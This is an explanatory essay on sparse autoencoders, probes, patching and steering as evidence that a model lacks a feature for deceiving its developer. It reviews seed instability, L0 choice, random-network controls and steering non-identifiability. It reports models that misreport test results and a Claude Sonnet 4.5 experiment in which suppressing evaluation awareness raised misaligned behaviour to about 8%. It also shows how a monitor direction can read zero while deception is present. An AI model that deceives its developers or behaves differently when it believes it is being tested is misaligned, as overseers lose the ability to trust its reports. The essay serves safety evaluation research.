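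Labelled examples can help find latents without relying on the latents' own labels or on angles. Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which selects the $k$ latents that together best predict a concept and trains a linear probe on only those. If adding one more latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. Adding a second latent clearly raised the score for the letter L, but extra latents made little difference for the letter N. A developer could do the same with transcripts in which a model did and did not deceive its developer, then read the labels of the selected latents to see what a keyword search would have missed.

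This approach needs labelled data, and a developer who has it could also train an ordinary probe on the full activations. In both the spelling experiments and the earlier tests on harmful requests, no latent performed as well as the ordinary probe. The latents can still help explain a detection, for instance by showing that a claim about test results triggered an alarm.

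## Retraining the dictionary to see which features return

A large dictionary that keeps its general latents may still be one of many that fit the activations equally well. A developer can check this by retraining it from a different random start. If "deceiving the developer" has a latent in one run and none in the next, its absence from a single dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

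### When the data allow only one dictionary

Put many activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. A dictionary that reconstructs them perfectly gives $X = DZ$, where the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions and each column of $Z$ lists how active the latents are on one token. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$ that mixes the latents,

$$X = DZ = (DQ)(Q^\top Z).$$

The dictionary $DQ$ fits exactly as well as $D$, so something other than fit has to decide between them.

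Suppose two latents have independent strengths, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A plot of one strength against the other is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data will reveal the original axes. Now suppose each strength is usually zero and the two are rarely active together. Most points then lie on two perpendicular lines, and this sparsity identifies the original axes, because only axes along those lines give most points a zero coordinate.

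It can do this only under certain conditions, one of which concerns the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most $k$ latents. Subtracting one such description from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which a spark above $2k$ rules out. In the pentagon from the first section, any three directions are dependent but no two are, so the spark is 3 and the rule covers only $k = 1$. With $k = 2$, descriptions are no longer always unique, because two of the pentagon's features can add up to a third feature.

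The training data must also be varied enough. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that, for $m$ latents with at most $k$ active, some set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about $10^{363}$ examples. The theorem doesn't show that this is the minimum, and far fewer may be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data.

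*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives more practical requirements for SAEs. Reconstruction must be good, and the data must cover the activations densely. Concepts that occur together need clearly distinct directions. They also need to occur in varied combinations, because an SAE can't separate two concepts that always appear together in its data. If every training passage about an AI deceiving its developer also involved secrecy, the data would not lead the dictionary to learn a separate latent for deception.

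Nobody has shown that the activations of real language models meet these conditions, and at least one classical guarantee can't apply. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a description with $k$ active latents is the sparsest one possible if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions. Any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, must include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.035. The guarantee therefore stops at 14 active latents, and researchers often train dictionaries of this shape with 64. Weaker guarantees may still hold. Nelson and colleagues call it "poorly understood" whether ordinary SAEs satisfy them, though they report that their own modified design comes close.

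They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different latents. The developer's log records which latents were active, so it could change between runs even if every direction stayed the same.

Rotating the activations, by contrast, only rotates the best dictionary, and each latent fires on the same tokens as before. If $R$ is a rotation, then $RX = (RD)Z$, with the same reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In practice, training on the original and rotated activations can produce different dictionaries if it uses Adam or standardises each coordinate first, because both depend on the axes. But a claim about latents depends mainly on the sparsity assumption and the training settings, including the random seed, rather than on the model's axes.

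### How many latents come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

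The two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared portion was 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

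In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate each latent's chance of returning. They looked for a close match in each of the other 95 dictionaries, again with a threshold of 0.7 but comparing only decoder directions. Most latents returned either nearly always or almost never, so a 30% overlap does not mean that each latent has a 30% chance of returning. The table gives the shares of stable latents (those that returned in at least 95% of runs) and unstable latents (at most 5%) for several designs, all with 16,384 latents.

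| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK (keeps only the $k$ strongest) | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

More training helps up to a point. The unstable share of the 64-latent TopK dictionaries levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

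The unstable latents matter less for the model's ordinary predictions. Removing them did little to worsen reconstruction or next-token loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. They also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and tend to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. These results are reassuring about common concepts but not about rare ones, such as deceiving the developer.

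Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents come from different choices of basis within the same region of activation space. In an artificial dataset, they confined 20 of 100 features to a two-dimensional subspace. Separate runs found the subspace, but the individual latents for those features returned only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents from different runs also spanned nearly the same subspace. If a deception feature lies in such a region, its latent might disappear between runs even though the dictionary keeps the information. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, so even a random direction would lie mostly inside it, and finding the deception direction there would be very weak evidence that the dictionary had kept that information.

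### Too few active latents

Besides the seed, the developer chooses the average number of active latents per token, known as L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a bad choice of L0 makes the latents themselves wrong, though many papers treat the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The autoencoder moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, that component was negative.

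Mixing features in this way lowers the reconstruction error. In a model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A developer who picked the dictionary with the lower error would have discarded the correct one. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, while setting it too low damaged all of them.

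Nobody knows the true number for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity across all pairs of latents, because mixing makes directions more alike. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this average jumped when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also predicted labelled concepts best near that point. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The check is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, since some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. A single L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others.

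In the TopK rows of the table, the lowest L0 gives the most stable latents, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs when fewer latents were active. A developer could therefore raise the agreement in a seed test by lowering L0 into the range where latents mix correlated features, but the runs would then agree on the wrong latents.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Dictionary learning can also be tested on networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE and then used it to predict where the latent fired. In many settings, the predictions scored similarly for random and trained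 networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn latents for individual words, and these are easy to label. Heap and colleagues counted how many distinct tokens each latent responded to. In trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A latent can therefore score highly for the label "deceiving the developer" even if it only detects the word "deceive".

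In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the autoencoders the correct size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

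The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder weights fixed at random values. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with the random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The restricted versions came close to ordinary SAEs on predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72), as they did on the label scores given earlier.

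These figures make the comparison look more damning than it is, because soft-frozen directions are far from random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, so it has plenty of room to learn. With the decoder completely fixed, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one design, and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6 for another. But in one setting, even fixed directions matched a trained SAE at predicting concepts, with a score of 0.70, because a large dictionary contains many chance matches. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs as such.

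Recurrence across seeds is some evidence that a latent reflects what the model learned, whereas a good label alone is not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but many latents still had high label scores.

### Separation that the design imposes

The form of the encoder also affects which latents an SAE can keep apart. In September 2026, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analysed what happens when latents with overlapping directions are active together. Take two features with directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, both active at strength 1. Some SAEs are tied, meaning that they read each latent along the same direction they use to rebuild it. A tied SAE without a constant term reads the first feature as

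$$u_1 \cdot (u_1 + u_2) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5,$$

which is too high. If the two are often active together, training reduces the error by turning their directions towards a right angle, whatever angle the model uses.

A constant of −0.5 corrects the reading in this case, but the reading is then only 0.5 when the first feature is active alone. An encoder with its own weights can avoid this error. With $e_1 = (u_1 - 0.5\,u_2)/0.75$, the reading is 1 whether or not the second feature is active, and the directions can keep their true angle. Costa and Tolooshams found that, as their theory predicts, the most constrained SAEs trained on Pythia-160M reduced the overlap between latents that fire together, while the less constrained ones left it in place. The theory covers small changes during which the same latents stay active, so it doesn't predict which latents a whole training run will produce.

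Suppose a model represents "describing a failed test" and "misleading the reader" as directions 60 degrees apart and often uses them together. Tied SAEs would tend to push the two directions further apart in every run, so agreement between runs would partly reflect the SAE design.

### Can training be made more consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject the view that unstable latents are unavoidable and argue that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error. Their score pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averages the cosines, ignoring sign:

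$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(u_i,\, u'_{\sigma(i)}\right)\right|.$$

Here $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries, and $\sigma$ is the pairing. TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, because an average cosine counts partial matches and the two studies looked at different parts of the network. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical dictionary would score.

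Rare latents were much less consistent than frequent ones. The average cosine was 0.96 for the most frequent group but 0.51 for latents that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens. Any latent for deceiving the developer would probably be among the rare ones.

Latents can be accurate even when consistency between runs is low. When Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on 80 artificial features, the latents matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched one another at only 0.77. With more latents than features, each run learned a somewhat different set to represent the same features.

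*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes dictionaries more consistent by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or of cluster centres that stand in for them, plus a small correction. On DINOv2, a vision model, this raised a similar consistency score from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Some of the gain may arise because the published pseudocode starts each direction at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres would start from the same dictionary. But the method also recovered known objects from image collages more accurately (about 0.94, against 0.81 for TopK), and agreement between runs can't explain that improvement. All these tests used vision models.

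Paulo and Belrose instead see a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and don't expect it to list the features a model truly uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise advises researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several. This is sensible when exploring a model, since a latent that helps to explain a behaviour is useful even if another run would have missed it. But it gives much less support to a claim that a feature is absent, which requires the dictionary's entries to be unique.

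### A retraining test for the developer

There is no standard number of runs. Song and colleagues used three per setting, Paulo and Belrose used nine, and Gerasimov and colleagues used 96.

1. Sweep L0 and find the point below which latents start to become more alike. Choose a main setting a little above it.
2. Train ten dictionaries at the main setting with different seeds. Then train three at each of four other settings: a quarter and four times the size, and half and double the L0. This makes 22 dictionaries. If half of all runs would produce the latent, ten runs have only a 0.1% chance of missing it ($0.5^{10}$). If only one run in 20 would, they have a 60% chance.
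3. Match latents by the cosine of their decoder directions, one to one for dictionaries of equal size and by nearest neighbour otherwise. Report the results at several thresholds, because 0.7 is only a convention. Then run the matched latents on the same text and check that they fire on the same tokens, since similar directions don't guarantee this.
4. Repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and on a dictionary with fixed random directions. If the labels or detection scores are just as good there, they are no evidence that the search works.
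5. Search every dictionary for deception, including the latents that appear in only one run.

The last step departs from common advice. Gerasimov and colleagues show that a developer can pool latents from many runs and keep the most reproducible ones, with little or no loss in reconstruction. Such a dictionary is good for describing what the model usually does, but it is risky for an absence claim because it leaves out latents that appear in few runs. A deception latent found in one run of 22 would still be a reason to investigate.

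If all 22 dictionaries lack the latent, the developer has fewer than 22 independent pieces of evidence. The runs share a model, a layer, training text and a preference for sparse codes, so they can all miss the same feature. Dorrell's result on "dog" and "labrador", for example, applies to every optimal dictionary, whatever its seed. The seeds may also be the same. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed.

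Suppose the model has the feature, but there is a 20% chance that no dictionary of this kind would ever learn it. Otherwise, each run has a 50% chance of finding it. A single run then has a 60% chance of missing the feature. The chance that ten runs all miss it is just over 20% ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^{10}$), but a reviewer who treated the runs as independent would put it at 0.6% ($0.6^{10}$). Adding more seeds cannot lower the chance below 20%. To lower it further, the developer has to change something the runs share, by training on transcripts of real deception, reading another layer or fitting a probe that needs no dictionary.

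## Judging evidence from steering

Neurons, probes and dictionaries are ways of reading a model. Steering changes the model's activations instead, so it can show that a direction affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. A developer can use this in a safety argument in two ways.

One way to steer a model is to add a direction to its activations. If adding the latent labelled "deceiving the developer" makes the model misreport its tests, the developer may conclude that the latent is the model's representation of deceiving the developer, and give more weight to the fact that it stayed inactive during the tests. Templeton and colleagues supported their interpretations of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents by checking that the concept was present when a latent fired, and that changing the latent's activation changed the model's behaviour to match. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous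 way to test whether latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

The second is to remove a direction. If the model behaves the same without it, the developer may conclude that the concept plays no part in the behaviour.

### Different vectors with the same effect

For small changes, a model's output responds to its activations almost linearly. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each score responds to each entry of the activation. If $n$ is a vector with $Jn = 0$, then

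$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + n$ steer the model equally well.

Suppose the output is a single deception score that depends only on the first of three coordinates, so $J = (1, 0, 0)$. Adding either $(1, 0, 0)$ or $(1, 2, 2)$ to the activation raises the score by 1, but the cosine between the two vectors is $1/3$ (an angle of about 71 degrees). A developer who found $(1, 2, 2)$ and confirmed by steering that it raises the score might use it as a monitor. On the activation $(4, -1, -1)$, the first coordinate raises the deception score by 4, but the monitor's output is $1 \times 4 + 2 \times (-1) + 2 \times (-1) = 0$.

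In a real model, there may be no direction with exactly zero effect, because $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary and usually has far more rows than columns. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $n$ would need to have no effect on any of them. Whether the problem matters in practice therefore depends on how many directions have effects too small to notice.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested whether changing a steering vector's direction changes its effect in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random perpendicular direction to each vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. They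 compared the scores from the original and altered vectors using Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random directions per trait, $d$ averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

Other tests gave less uniform results. With 50 random directions, the average $d$ was above 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of model and trait, and reached 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. In a test across types of prompt, the average $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. They also compared each vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ stayed below 0.27. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors point partly in opposite directions. Their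 similar scores may mean that both are good steering vectors, but it is also possible that neither changed the sentiment much.

The perpendicular directions changed the model's outputs a good deal, but mostly in ways that the trait classifiers didn't register. When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared next-token scores, adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had. They emphasise that this was less than the distance between the outputs of the steering vector and a random one, with a ratio of 0.47 to 0.73. But geometry alone would give about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt 2$ times that length apart.

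The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the theorem. A trait score cannot pick out one direction, but a finer measurement of the output might rule out many of the alternatives. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions from where activations vary, not from $J$, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that the two agree. They also stress that steering still works, and that they did not test whether constraints such as sparsity or independence could single out a direction. That untested question matters for dictionaries, because a latent's direction comes from a sparsity penalty and not from steering. Their result shows that successful steering adds little to the case that the latent is right, but it doesn't show that the latent is wrong.

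### A dormant direction that appears causal

Patching looks like a stricter test, since it uses values that the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. To patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces $h_B$ with

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

If the model then answers $B$ as though it had read $A$, the direction seems to carry whatever differs between the prompts.

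Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. An input $x$ produces the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

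Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The activations are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and the formula gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had changed the third unit. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch wrote that difference into the dormant unit, which the network never uses.

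Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the earlier kind of sentence, where John gives something away and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. To do this, the model relies on the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. They searched in one MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

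| Patched part | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected component, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if the layer had learned to represent name order.

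Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for a disconnected component also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the direction of the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the obviously faithful one. Its component $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ has no effect on the output because the changes in the two units cancel out. Patching along the remaining component, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

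Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the model's preference by nearly half is a large effect for one component, since three such components could change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction could succeed without capturing anything general. If such effects generalized, Wu and colleagues would consider them evidence of hidden causal structure in the network rather than an illusion.

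Part of the disagreement is about the choice of basis. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one, so the distinction between them is artificial in that network. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The reply weakens the test for disconnected components, but it doesn't explain why the whole MLP layer had less effect than one direction inside it.

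### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a general explanation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on two prompts, and let $w$ be the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. To first order, patching the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$. If we split the activation into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to this total. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (3, -2)$, patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, while patching only the first coordinate has an effect of 3. The whole patch has a smaller effect because it includes the second coordinate's effect of $-2$.

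Training that rewards larger effects will favor such parts. On movie reviews, a direction trained this way at the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output 3.0 times as far as copying the entire state did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the entire state, most of the excess disappeared. A direction found as a difference of means should show no excess to first order if the paired prompts differ along a single direction.

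If a developer reports that a trained direction strongly controls deception, a reviewer can ask what happens when the developer patches the whole activation at the same place. If that has a much smaller effect, it would suggest that the training created part of the result. An equal effect doesn't prove that the direction is right, because in the toy network, patching the whole layer, the third unit or the illusory direction always gives 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching, so their numbers don't apply to adding or removing a direction.

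### When removing a direction changes nothing

To remove a latent, researchers usually subtract its contribution and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\, u_i.$$

If the latent is inactive, $f_i(h) = 0$, so removing it leaves the activation unchanged ($h' = h$). A developer who has reported that the deception latent never fired therefore learns nothing new by removing it and rerunning the same tests. Removal also cannot lower a rate of deception that is already zero. The experiment is informative only in cases where the model deceives and the latent fires.

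Removing a latent may have no effect because other latents carry the same information. Suppose a model misreports a failed test whenever $f_1 + f_2 \geq 1$, and both latents are active at strength 1. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the model still misreports the test. Removing both stops the misreporting. A developer who tested each latent separately would see no effect, even though the two together cause the behavior. When a dictionary splits a concept across eleven latents, testing the concept's effect requires removing all eleven together, including any whose labels don't mention deception.

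Copies of the information can also exist elsewhere in the model, so if a developer removes a direction at one token, a later attention block can bring the information back from earlier tokens. Makelov and colleagues add that some components are normally inactive but take over when another is removed. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that this backup behaviour can make an important component look unimportant.

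To check that a concept was removed, the developer can train a new probe for it afterwards, at the same layer and every later one. If the probe still works, the model still has the information, so unchanged behaviour is weak evidence about whether the model uses it. A probe that fails is better evidence that the removal worked, though the information could survive in a form a linear probe can't detect. The developer should also show that the same procedure, applied to some other concept, can change a behaviour known to depend on that concept.

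Small effects are also easy to miss. If removing the direction cut the rate of deception from 10% to 5%, comparing 100 runs with the direction and 100 without it would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Removing a direction can also mislead when it does change behaviour. In the toy network, removing the illusory direction from $(5, 0, 5)$ gives $(2.5, -2.5, 5)$, and the output falls to zero. The third unit still holds the input, but the second unit, which is normally dormant, now cancels its effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same concern about safety edits, which might suppress a behaviour while leaving intact the mechanism the model normally uses to produce it, but they leave testing this to future work.

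### How well sparse autoencoders steer

The weight of a null result also depends on how well the tool steers when the concept is known to matter. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. Each method was tested on detecting text that contained a concept and on steering the model to bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

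| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE latent. Fine-tuning also did much better than the latents, scoring 0.615 to 0.741 depending on the method.

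For safety arguments, the differences between the columns matter more than the ranking. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. A direction can therefore be a good monitor even if adding it has little effect, and weak steering is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Strong steering also does not show that a direction would make a good monitor.

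Some of the SAEs' poor performance came from their labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents whose machine-written labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags people had given Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting.

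This is a fair correction to AxBench, but it is less helpful for rare concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with too few posts, filtered out latents with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They showed that some well-labelled latents steer well, but not that every concept has one. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, so it is important to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the damage.

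### Suppressing evaluation awareness

The most prominent use of steering in a safety assessment is the evaluation-awareness experiment for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, in which steering raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the researchers had found that the model became more aware of evaluations during later training, and that latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became more active. The researchers steered against these latents and against directions from contrasting pairs such as "The following is a fiction scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The model then mentioned being tested less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

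This experiment avoids many of the problems with null results because steering changed the model's behavior. The original 0% therefore depended on a state of the model that an intervention could disturb, even if the steering vector isn't the model's only representation of evaluation awareness. The change is harder to explain, since the model might have misbehaved because it no longer suspected a test or because the steering damaged it.

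Random directions are the usual control for damage. Researchers should give them the same length as the steering vector and apply them at the same layers and tokens. These directions can do considerable damage themselves, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's next-token scores show. If the evaluation-awareness vector were no different from a random direction, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of raising misbehaviour more than each of 19 random directions does. If several random directions also raise misbehaviour to about 8%, we can conclude little about evaluation awareness from the result.

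A direction drawn uniformly at random is a fairly weak control in steering experiments. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a random direction lies mainly outside them, so it may disturb the model less than a meaningful direction of the same length. Randomly chosen latents, or vectors made from contrasting prompts about unrelated subjects, would be fairer controls.

Neither kind of control would show that the vector affects only the model's belief about being tested. A latent labelled "AI safety" might also represent the model's concern for behaving safely, and suppressing that could cause misbehaviour whether or not the model suspects a test. Researchers could check this by applying the same vector in conversations that give the model no reason to suspect a test. If misbehaviour rises as much there, reduced awareness of testing does not explain it. Models trained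 to act differently in evaluations, which Hua has also worked on, would allow a direct test because the researchers know in advance what successful steering should reveal.

For the same reasons, 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the Google DeepMind team's pragmatic approach, calls 8% "more believable" than 0%. That is reasonable if it means only that the 0% figure was suspect. The true rate could be below 8% if steering caused some of the misbehaviour, or above 8% if the model was still partly aware that it was being tested.

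Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic has continued this line of work. The company now looks for evaluation awareness that the model never mentions, and studies what happens when it suppresses the internal representations of that awareness. Good behavior under suppression would be reassuring only if the suppression had worked. Showing that the model mentions tests less often isn't enough to establish this, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. After steering, the developer would need to read the activations with a probe or text readout that wasn't used to choose the vector, and show that the suspicion was gone.

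## Measuring how often a search finds what is there, and wording the result

Comparing dictionaries, retraining them and steering the model each test one part of a search. A reviewer of the developer's report also needs to know the search sensitivity, which is the probability that the whole search finds a feature that is there. The lower this probability, the less a search that finds nothing supports an absence claim.

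### What a failed search is worth

Suppose a reviewer, before hearing about the search, gives a probability $\pi$ to the model having a feature for deceiving the developer. If the search has sensitivity $s$ and never reports a feature that isn't there, then after it finds nothing the probability is

$$P(\text{feature} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}.$$

The formula is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models, of which 100 have the feature ($\pi = 10\%$). At 60% sensitivity, the search finds the feature in 60 models and misses it in 40. It also finds nothing in the 900 models without the feature, so it finds nothing in 940 models, and 40 of those (4.3%) have the feature. At 10% sensitivity, it finds nothing in 990 models, and 90 of those (9.1%) have the feature. Finding nothing at that sensitivity lowers the reviewer's estimate by less than one percentage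 point.

| Sensitivity | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 86% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

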